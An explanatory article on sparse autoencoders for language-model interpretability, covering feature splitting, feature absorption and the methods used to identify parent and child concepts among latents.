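# Hierarchy in sparse autoencoder features: splitting, absorption and designs that recover parent and child concepts

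## How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts often correspond to concepts, some more general than others. For example, one part may respond to every word that starts with S, and another only to the word "short". Research on hierarchy in SAEs examines how the general parts relate to the specific ones. As an SAE grows, a general part may split into narrower ones (feature splitting) or stop responding in cases that a specific part already covers (feature absorption). Absorption in particular makes a label such as "starts with S" hard to trust, and several groups have designed SAEs to keep the general and specific concepts apart.

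### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. A list of $d$ numbers is also a vector in a space with $d$ dimensions, and most work on SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, the activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum,

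$$x \approx \sum_i c_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $c_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present. On the token "short", the sum would include a direction for "starts with S", a direction for the word itself, and others for grammar and context.

Much evidence supports the hypothesis, but it remains unsettled. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which days and months lie on circles, so a single direction cannot represent them, and note that researchers still dispute how to interpret the circles.

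A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model can use far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, along directions that overlapped slightly. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

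Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how a network can tolerate this interference. The inner product of any two is −1/2. If one feature is present with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. So superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of dimensions needed for accurate linear readings grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, though roughly with the square of the number present together.

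Superposition may also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, academic citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Researchers use SAEs to undo superposition. An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector that goes into it, and each of its hidden units is a latent. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that fired:

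$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $z$ is the list of latent activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most values to zero.

Each latent $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with $e_i$ and adds the offset. The function $\sigma$ then either keeps the result as the activation $z_i$ or sets $z_i$ to zero. The decoder adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, so a latent with zero activation contributes nothing.

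The decoder directions form the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

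$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The two terms trade off against each other because, at a fixed dictionary size, fewer active latents usually mean a worse reconstruction. Researchers report an SAE's sparsity as its L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

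This loss uses no labels and does not reward a latent for matching a concept. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation vector, fire only one at a time, and reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. Better reconstruction and sparsity scores are therefore weak evidence that the latents match concepts.

### Four ways to keep most latents silent

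The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues combine a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, where $S(z)$ is the sum of the latent activations. The penalty gives training a smooth signal, but it depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. Suppose one latent, with a decoder direction of length 1, should fire at strength $t$. Minimising $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = t - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly whenever it fires, an effect called shrinkage.

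Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains. Halving the encoder's weights and offsets and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1.

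Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at $k$. The training loss is then the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The drawback is that a token with little content gets as many latents as one with a lot of content.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule by applying the limit to a whole batch rather than to each input. From a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, so the average stays at $k$ per input while individual inputs vary. In their experiments, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Because the selection depends on the other inputs in the batch, they replace it after training with a fixed threshold estimated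 from the smallest activations kept in several batches.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which training adjusts. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. The sparsity penalty $S(z)$ is the number of active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no slope that training can use, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an estimated slope for inputs close to the threshold. Researchers cannot set L0 directly, as they can with TopK, so they need several runs with different values of $\lambda$ to reach a target L0.

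*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that researchers regarded BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. For questions of hierarchy, the four methods are more alike than their details suggest, because each discourages extra active latents, either through a penalty in the loss or through a limit on how many can be active.

### Latents and features

Early papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, used the word "feature" both for a concept in the language model and for a hidden unit of the SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" only for a concept that the language model represents, and calls a hidden unit of the SAE a "latent". A latent may capture a feature, part of one, or a mix of several.

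Separating latents from features matters because researchers can inspect a latent directly but have to infer a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. So when a latent labelled "starts with S" fails to activate on a word beginning with S, the SAE might be at fault or the label might never have fitted, and deciding which takes evidence from outside the SAE.

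### Why each latent has two directions

Researchers usually let a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ in an SAE, though in some other autoencoders they force the two to match. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a comment published with the original paper, Nanda argued that the directions differ because the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, while the decoder has to represent it.

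Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping feature directions, "cat" at $(1, 0)$ and "happy" at $(1, 1)$. A reading along the "cat" direction gives 1 both for a text about a cat and for a happy text with no cat in it. A reading along $(1, -1)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A good "cat" latent would therefore have $(1, 0)$ as its decoder direction and $(1, -1)$ as its encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between them. Bricken and colleagues saw this in practice with three latents that responded to different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text). The latents' decoder directions were close together, while their encoder directions were further apart.

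Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder being free to point in different directions. A general latent's encoder can point so far away from a specific concept that the latent never activates when that concept is present. Its decoder direction can still look like a clean match for the general concept, so inspecting the decoder alone would not reveal the problem.

### Probes, recall and ablation

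To test whether a latent tracks "starts with S", researchers need a reference that does not come from the SAE, usually a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended on a word whose letter the model had to supply. They collected the activations at that last word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the data, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, stood out as closely aligned with the probe's direction.

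A probe is limited as a reference because it shows that information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties are readable even in randomly initialised networks. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also show that a probe and a feature direction are different kinds of object. If a change of coordinates $A$ turns $x$ into $Ax$, a feature direction $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings. By this reasoning, a probe belongs with encoder directions, and comparing it with a decoder direction requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space. Researchers often make that comparison, and it is often informative, but a modest cosine similarity is hard to interpret by itself.

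A $k$-sparse probe uses only $k$ latents as input, instead of the raw activations. Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those alone. With $k = 1$, this tests how well a single latent detects the concept. If the score rises sharply at $k = 2$, two latents probably share the concept.

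The scores come from treating a latent as a classifier for some property of a token. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that have the property, and recall is the share of the tokens with the property that it fires on. Suppose 100 tokens in a sample start with S, and a latent fires on 80 tokens, 76 of which start with S. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.76. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.84, and is high only when both are high. One "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B had an F1 of 0.81. Among the SAEs they tested on that model, those with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. No SAE matched the probes.

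Low recall is easy to overlook because people usually label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and these don't include the inputs it misses. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all of those firings, but it also fits many tokens on which the latent doesn't fire.

Precision and recall describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Ablation tests whether what the latent adds through the decoder affects the model's output. The researcher inserts the SAE into the running model and adds back its reconstruction error, so that the insertion alone changes nothing. Setting one latent to zero then removes $z_i d_i$ from the activation vector, and the researcher measures how the output changes. For first letters, Chanin and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the correct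 letter minus its average score for the 25 others. A large drop in this difference means that the model's answer depended on that latent's contribution.

### One latent or two

For example, let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short". Ignoring all other directions, $x = s + w$ on the token "short" and $x = s$ on other tokens that start with S. Chanin and colleagues compare two small dictionaries that reconstruct all of these vectors exactly. In one, a general latent adds $s$, a specific latent adds $w$, and both fire on "short". In the other, the specific latent adds $s + w$ by itself, and the general latent fires on the other S-tokens but not on "short".

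In the first dictionary, a reader can take the label "starts with S" literally. In the second, that latent doesn't fire on "short", which lowers its recall, but the dictionary uses one active latent on the word instead of two and loses no information, since "short" always starts with S. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't determine whether one latent or two should fire on "short".

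## What makes one feature the parent of another

A researcher who says that a "starts with S" latent should have fired on "short" assumes that "starts with S" is a parent of "short". Researchers have no agreed definition of a parent. Some definitions are based on which concepts occur together, some on when latents fire, and others on the geometry of directions. They give the same answer for easy pairs such as "punctuation mark" and "comma", but not for harder ones.

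### Implication

For Chanin and colleagues, two features form a hierarchy when the child implies the parent, so that the parent is present every time the child is. Written as probabilities, with one addition, this is

$$P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent}) < 1.$$

The added inequality prevents two features that always appear together from being parents of each other. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 tokens, 600 start with S and 12 of those are the word "short". The first probability, that a "short" token starts with S, is 1, while the second, that a token starting with S is "short", is 12/600, or 0.02. These probabilities are calculated from the text, so they don't depend on which latents an SAE learns.

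A child concept can be a kind of its parent or a specific aspect of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, a study of SAEs trained on images, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count "tennis" as a child of "sport", and "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because the racket is one specific aspect of the game. In their account, the child's presence typically implies the parent's, and in a good hierarchy an active child latent always comes with an active parent latent.

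Implication also depends on the sample. If every passage about volcanoes in a sample happens to be in Spanish, "volcano" implies "Spanish" until the sample includes a volcano passage in another language. A feature present on every input is a parent of every other feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from a tree of features whose root is always present, and left the root out when they counted the features to recover.

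### Co-occurrence, products and multiple parents

Features can occur together often without forming a hierarchy. "Doctor" and "hospital" appear in many of the same passages, but each also appears without the other. Correlation can't show which of two features is the parent, because it is symmetric.

Independent attributes are a harder case. If 10% of shapes are red, 30% are triangles and the two attributes are independent, then 10% of triangles are red and 3% of all shapes are red triangles. Neither attribute is the other's parent, but "red triangle" implies both, so under implication alone it is a child of each. Bussmann and colleagues explain that an SAE can use one fewer active latent by merging the two attributes into a single "red triangle" latent (feature composition). Such a latent would pass a test for implication even if the language model represents only the two separate attributes.

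One way to tell the cases apart is to check whether the child adds anything to its parents. If the activation vector on a red triangle is only the sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions, there is no third feature. On the word "short", however, the vector is $s + w$, so removing the parent direction $s$ leaves $w$, the part specific to that word.

"Short" also has more than one parent, because it starts with S and is usually an adjective. Neither property implies the other, since "sing" isn't an adjective and "tall" doesn't start with S. A tree allows only one parent per child, so it must drop one of the links. A directed acyclic graph, in which links run from general to specific and never form a loop, can keep both. Grandien and colleagues use such graphs and delete any direct link that a longer path already implies. Bussmann and colleagues also found latents with several parents when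 they linked the latents of small SAEs to those of larger ones. They kept only the most similar parent for each latent so that they could draw the result as a tree, and they acknowledge that this hides some of the structure.

The link between "short" and "adjective" is also inexact. "Short" always starts with S, but it is a verb in "to short a stock". Strict implication would therefore reject "adjective" as a parent of "short", though most people would accept it, so a practical test needs some tolerance.

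Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, express these relations with sets. A concept $C$ is the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent $i$ has its own set $N_i$, the inputs on which it fires. A child concept is a subset of its parent, and a product such as "red triangle" is the intersection of two sets. Ideally the latents' sets would be nested in the same way as the concepts. Absorption means that part of the child concept lies outside the parent latent's set:

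$$\mu(C_{\text{child}} \setminus N_{\text{parent}}) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ measures the share of the data. In place of a tree, Zhang and colleagues use a lattice, which orders the sets picked out by groups of latents firing together. Adding a latent to a group can only shrink its set, and a set can sit inside several larger ones, so multiple parents need no special treatment.

### Activation coverage

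In practice, researchers usually test for implication between latents. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this test activation coverage. Latent $p$ counts as a parent of latent $c$ if

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : z_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } z_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : z_c(x) > 0\}} > \tau,$$

where $\#$ counts inputs and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If the candidate child fires on 200 tokens and the candidate parent fires on 190 of them, coverage is 0.95.

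Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 and use a variant that gives more weight to inputs on which the child fires strongly. They first discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because a share estimated from so few cases is unreliable. A higher threshold gives a smaller graph, though in their tests it did not change how the SAE designs compared.

An older measure, masked cosine similarity, also takes the strength of firing into account. In the version Bricken and colleagues introduced, one computes the cosine similarity between the activations of latents A and B on the tokens where A fires, repeats this for the tokens where B fires, and keeps the larger value. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so this version finds related latents but doesn't show which is the parent. Bussmann and colleagues made the measure directional by using only the tokens where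 the candidate child fires. They also multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to links that involve barely active latents, and accepted pairs that scored above 0.6.

Masked cosine similarity is closely related to coverage. Suppose that every nonzero activation counts as 1, the child fires on $n$ tokens, and the parent fires on $m$ of those. The child's list is then $n$ ones, the parent's list has $m$ ones, and their cosine similarity is

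$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} = \sqrt{\text{coverage}}.$$

So this binary version ranks candidate parents exactly as coverage does, but its values are higher. For example, a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of 0.36. Cao and colleagues compared binary and ordinary activations, with and without scaling by maximum activation. The unscaled binary version found the most pairs that met their stricter definition of a hierarchy, and the scaled version with ordinary activations found the fewest.

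### False parents

Coverage can link unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues give an example from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Latent 3098 fires on about 20% of tokens, with no pattern they could interpret, and its decoder direction lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Yet most of the less frequent, interpretable latents have perfect coverage with 3098 as the parent.

Frequent firing can't be the whole explanation, because a latent that fired at random on 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings. The example comes from a Tree SAE, a design that silences a latent whenever its assigned parent is silent, so 3098 covers every firing of any latent assigned to it. The problem also occurs in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries. Cao and colleagues found a latent there that covered two others with scores above 0.98, although one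 of the two represented an unrelated concept.

Very broad latents also cause problems at a larger scale. For each latent in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest latent that covered at least 70% of its firings. When the covering latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs truly matched a general concept with a more specific one, such as "news media" with "Reuters" or "CNN". But for 87% of the children, the covering latent fired on at least 1% of tokens. Grandien and colleagues remove any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary because such latents are often noise, but this could also remove a parent that really is that general.

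In the other example from Cao and colleagues, latent 1343 fires mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage gives it three children. Two respond to narrower cases of the same concept, but the third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 fires only weakly on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero. Removing broad latents wouldn't help here. Raising $\tau$ wouldn't remove the link either, because the coverage is already perfect.

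The shape of a latent's firing region can produce a false hierarchy. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so if it fires on one cluster of points, it will often fire on clusters further out in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters in a plane, with no parent-child relations among the labels. The region where all of an inner cluster's latents fired together contained 92–95% of its outer neighbour, while the corresponding region for the outer cluster contained 70–73% of the inner one.

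Some links are harder to classify as true or false. In an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables beneath it. Swimming pools and billiards tables look nothing alike, but they share the word "pool", and CLIP learned from captions. The link may therefore describe CLIP accurately even though it is wrong as a classification of objects.

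### True parents that coverage misses

Absorption causes the opposite error. The "starts with S" latent has a coverage of 1 if it and the more specific latent both fire on "short", but 0 if only the specific latent fires. The features and the text are the same in both cases, and "short" still implies "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues found the second pattern in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. A search based on coverage would reject 6510 as a parent of 1085 because of this absorption. Such a search therefore finds less of the underlying hierarchy in SAEs with more absorption.

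Coverage can also change with sparsity alone. Zhang and colleagues tracked parent and child latents for first letters across SAEs with increasing L0. The probability that the parent latent fired when the child did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At the highest L0, the parent latents were so broad that they also covered other concepts, so the SAE with the highest probability did not have the cleanest hierarchy.

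The test cannot detect partial absorption, because a parent latent that fires weakly still counts as active. Grandien and colleagues therefore also check whether the parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child, and whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child. In a TopK SAE trained on images, links that passed the 0.9 threshold still scored low on both checks.

### Parent and child directions

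Geometric definitions don't depend on when latents fire. If the child concept has direction $v_c$ and the parent $v_p$, the idea is that

$$v_c = v_p + r, \qquad r^\top v_p = 0,$$

so the child contains the whole parent direction plus a residual $r$ at right angles to it. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) credits the condition to Kiho Park and colleagues and gives the reasoning behind it: making a concept more specific should not disturb the general one. The condition also identifies the parent. Subtracting the child from the parent gives $-r$, whose inner product with the child is $-\lVert r \rVert^2$ rather than zero.

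*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested this on pairs such as "mammal" and "dog" from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The average cosine similarity between parent and child was about 0.72, and the residuals were nearly at right angles to the parents. Under the formula, a cosine of 0.72 means the residual is almost as long as the parent vector. Residuals of children with the same parent pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine of about −0.30.

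*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduced the pattern with word vectors fitted only to how often words appear together, so the pattern does not require a special mechanism for hierarchy.

It can also fail where the hierarchy is beyond dispute, as in mathematics, where every abelian group is by definition a group but not every group is abelian. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for 97 mathematical structures by averaging a model's activations on texts about each one. The vectors reflected how closely related two structures were, but not which of them included the other. Across 520 pairs, texts about the specific structure scored higher on the general structure's vector than the reverse in only 54–59% of cases, which was not reliably better than chance.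 Switching to Park and colleagues' method of estimating directions did not help. The activations did contain the missing information, because a linear probe ranked true statements above near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian, about 85% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion.

The definition is also hard to apply to SAE decoders. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, and two vectors of equal length can satisfy the formula only if they are identical. Researchers can still compare two directions by cosine similarity, but this is symmetric, so it can't show which feature is the parent.

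The other problem is that a child latent need not contain the whole child concept. When the parent and child latents both fire on "short", the child adds only $w$, which is orthogonal to $s$, but when the child fires alone, it adds $s + w$, the form that the geometric definition requires. A child decoder direction made of the parent direction plus a residual is therefore a sign of absorption, and cleanly separated latents don't show it. Bussmann and colleagues saw this in artificial data, where a standard SAE's child latents resembled the parent directions and a Matryoshka SAE's mostly did not.

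### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues keep coverage but add a geometric test that allows for either arrangement. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The reconstruction score is

$$S_{\text{res}}(p, c) = \min\left( {d_c^*}^\top d_c,\ {d_c^*}^\top d_p \right),$$

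where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent latents. With all vectors at length 1, the inner products are cosine similarities. Taking the smaller of the two means that both latents have to help rebuild the child concept. In their experiments, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe.

The score removes both false parents. Coverage had assigned ten children to the dense latent 3098, but that latent's alignment with their probes was very low, ranking only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 latents. Latent 1343 scored high with its two time-related children and much lower with the political one.

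Coverage is still necessary, because alignment alone can pick the wrong parent. One of the time-related children, latent 7487, represents "Monday". Latent 1343 was only the third-best match for the "Monday" probe. The second-best was latent 4002, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. Latent 4002's direction fits because the tokens look alike, but the latent is not a more general version of "Monday".

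In the "short" example, let $s$ and $w$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose the probe points along $s + w$. If both latents fire, their decoder directions are $s$ and $w$, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the probe. If the specific latent has absorbed the parent, the similarities are about 0.71 for the parent and 1 for the child. The score is about 0.71 in both cases, so it can identify a pair that coverage misses.

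That result depends on the probe. A probe only has to distinguish "short" from other tokens, and the direction $w$ does this without $s$. If training produced a probe along $w$, its inner product with the parent direction would be 0, and a true pair would fail. Cao and colleagues rejected the child latent's encoder as a reference for a similar reason. In their simplified model with two latents, the encoder direction is approximately $d_c - k\,d_p$, where $k = d_p^\top d_c$, so its inner product with the parent direction is about $k - k = 0$ whether or not the pair is related. Their probes contained enough of the parent direction to separate the true children of latent 1343 from the false one, but the definition doesn't guarantee this for other concepts.

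Cao and colleagues require a pair of latents to pass both tests, so the pair fails if the parent does not activate on the inputs that activate the child, no matter how well their directions align.

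## How features split as the dictionary grows

Researchers first noticed general and specific latents for the same concept by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64 strings, which seemed to fire on every token in them. The middle one had three base64 latents, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

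Two of the three latents were easy to label, because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third was harder to label until the researchers noticed its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces, which led them to find that it fired on base64 strings that decode to ASCII text. Together the three latents seemed to cover everything the original latent had, but none of them represented base64 in general.

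The digit latent also affected the language model's predictions differently, giving less support to another digit coming next. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The distinction is therefore useful for predicting the next token, even though it comes from how text is split into tokens.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw the same thing in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

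The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the smaller ones lacked. A group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest, and some of the rarer chemical elements had latents only in larger dictionaries. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one in $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of live latents (those that still fire after training). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept had to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens for a 50% chance of having its own latent. Even that dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

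### Stitching two dictionaries together

A larger dictionary can therefore improve on a smaller one by dividing up concepts or adding new ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish these two cases. They applied it to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also applied it to two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

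Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions $z_i d_i$, so a researcher can add the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller SAE trained on the same activations. The researcher then measures the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs a unit vector $s$ exactly, adding $s$ again gives $2s$ and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

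Testing every combination of latents this way would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used decoder directions as a shortcut. They counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma. Comparing the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, they classed 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) as novel and the other 879 (57%) as reconstruction latents. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

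The shortcut is only approximate. When latents were added one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. Almost a third of the latents that resembled old ones therefore also added something new. The 43% share of novel latents would also change with the threshold. Still, novel latents seem to come mainly from the difference in dictionary size. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents were reconstruction latents.

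Adding a reconstruction latent to the smaller SAE usually duplicates information, so it has to replace its counterparts there. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the similarity threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. A single swap almost always lowered L0 but generally raised the error. They moved in stages from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents first and then making the swaps, and the error fell on average along the way. Novel latents raised L0 and improved accuracy, while the swaps mainly improved sparsity.

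### Latents that combine several concepts

In some of the connected groups, one latent had split into two. In others, a single latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which suggested feature composition. Bricken and colleagues had also found that latents could both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the links between sizes did not form a tree.

In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE has a latent for each of the nine combinations but none for "blue" or "square" alone. With ten colours and ten shapes, the gap would widen to 100 latents for the combinations versus 20 for the separate colours and shapes.

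Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 hidden units, called meta-latents, and about four were active for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

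To test whether these descriptions were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. So latents from small dictionaries can be combined to approximate latents from large ones.

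However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. Some of the parts it found were associations rather than components of the concept. For instance, it broke down the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-SAE is also itself trained to use sparse combinations, so the parts it finds are not necessarily basic.

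Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken down further. They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete, because larger ones contain novel latents, and that many latents in large SAEs are not basic, because a meta-SAE can break them down. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one for the task. In their tests with single-latent probes, the best size varied by dataset. When they tested removing one concept without disturbing others, scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew.

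### Which level of detail is real

When Bricken and colleagues first described splitting, they conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". In their account, the language model has many features with similar effects on its output, and these features lie in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so one latent summarizes a whole cluster. On this view, the most finely split latents are closest to what the model represents.

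Their main evidence was that finer latents predicted different words. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup". The conjecture also explained some odd latents in small dictionaries that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries had many "P" latents for different contexts, each with its own effect on the output.

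The opposing argument is that training for sparsity creates many of the finer latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits Demian Till with some of the early work linking splitting to sparsity. Till's 2024 argument assumes that the language model has a smaller set of basic features, such as "the" and "algebra", and that some of them often occur together. Training penalizes every active latent, so the SAE can lower its loss by giving a frequent pair its own latent. A wider dictionary has room for more such pairs, so its latents look more specific even though the language model's features have not changed.

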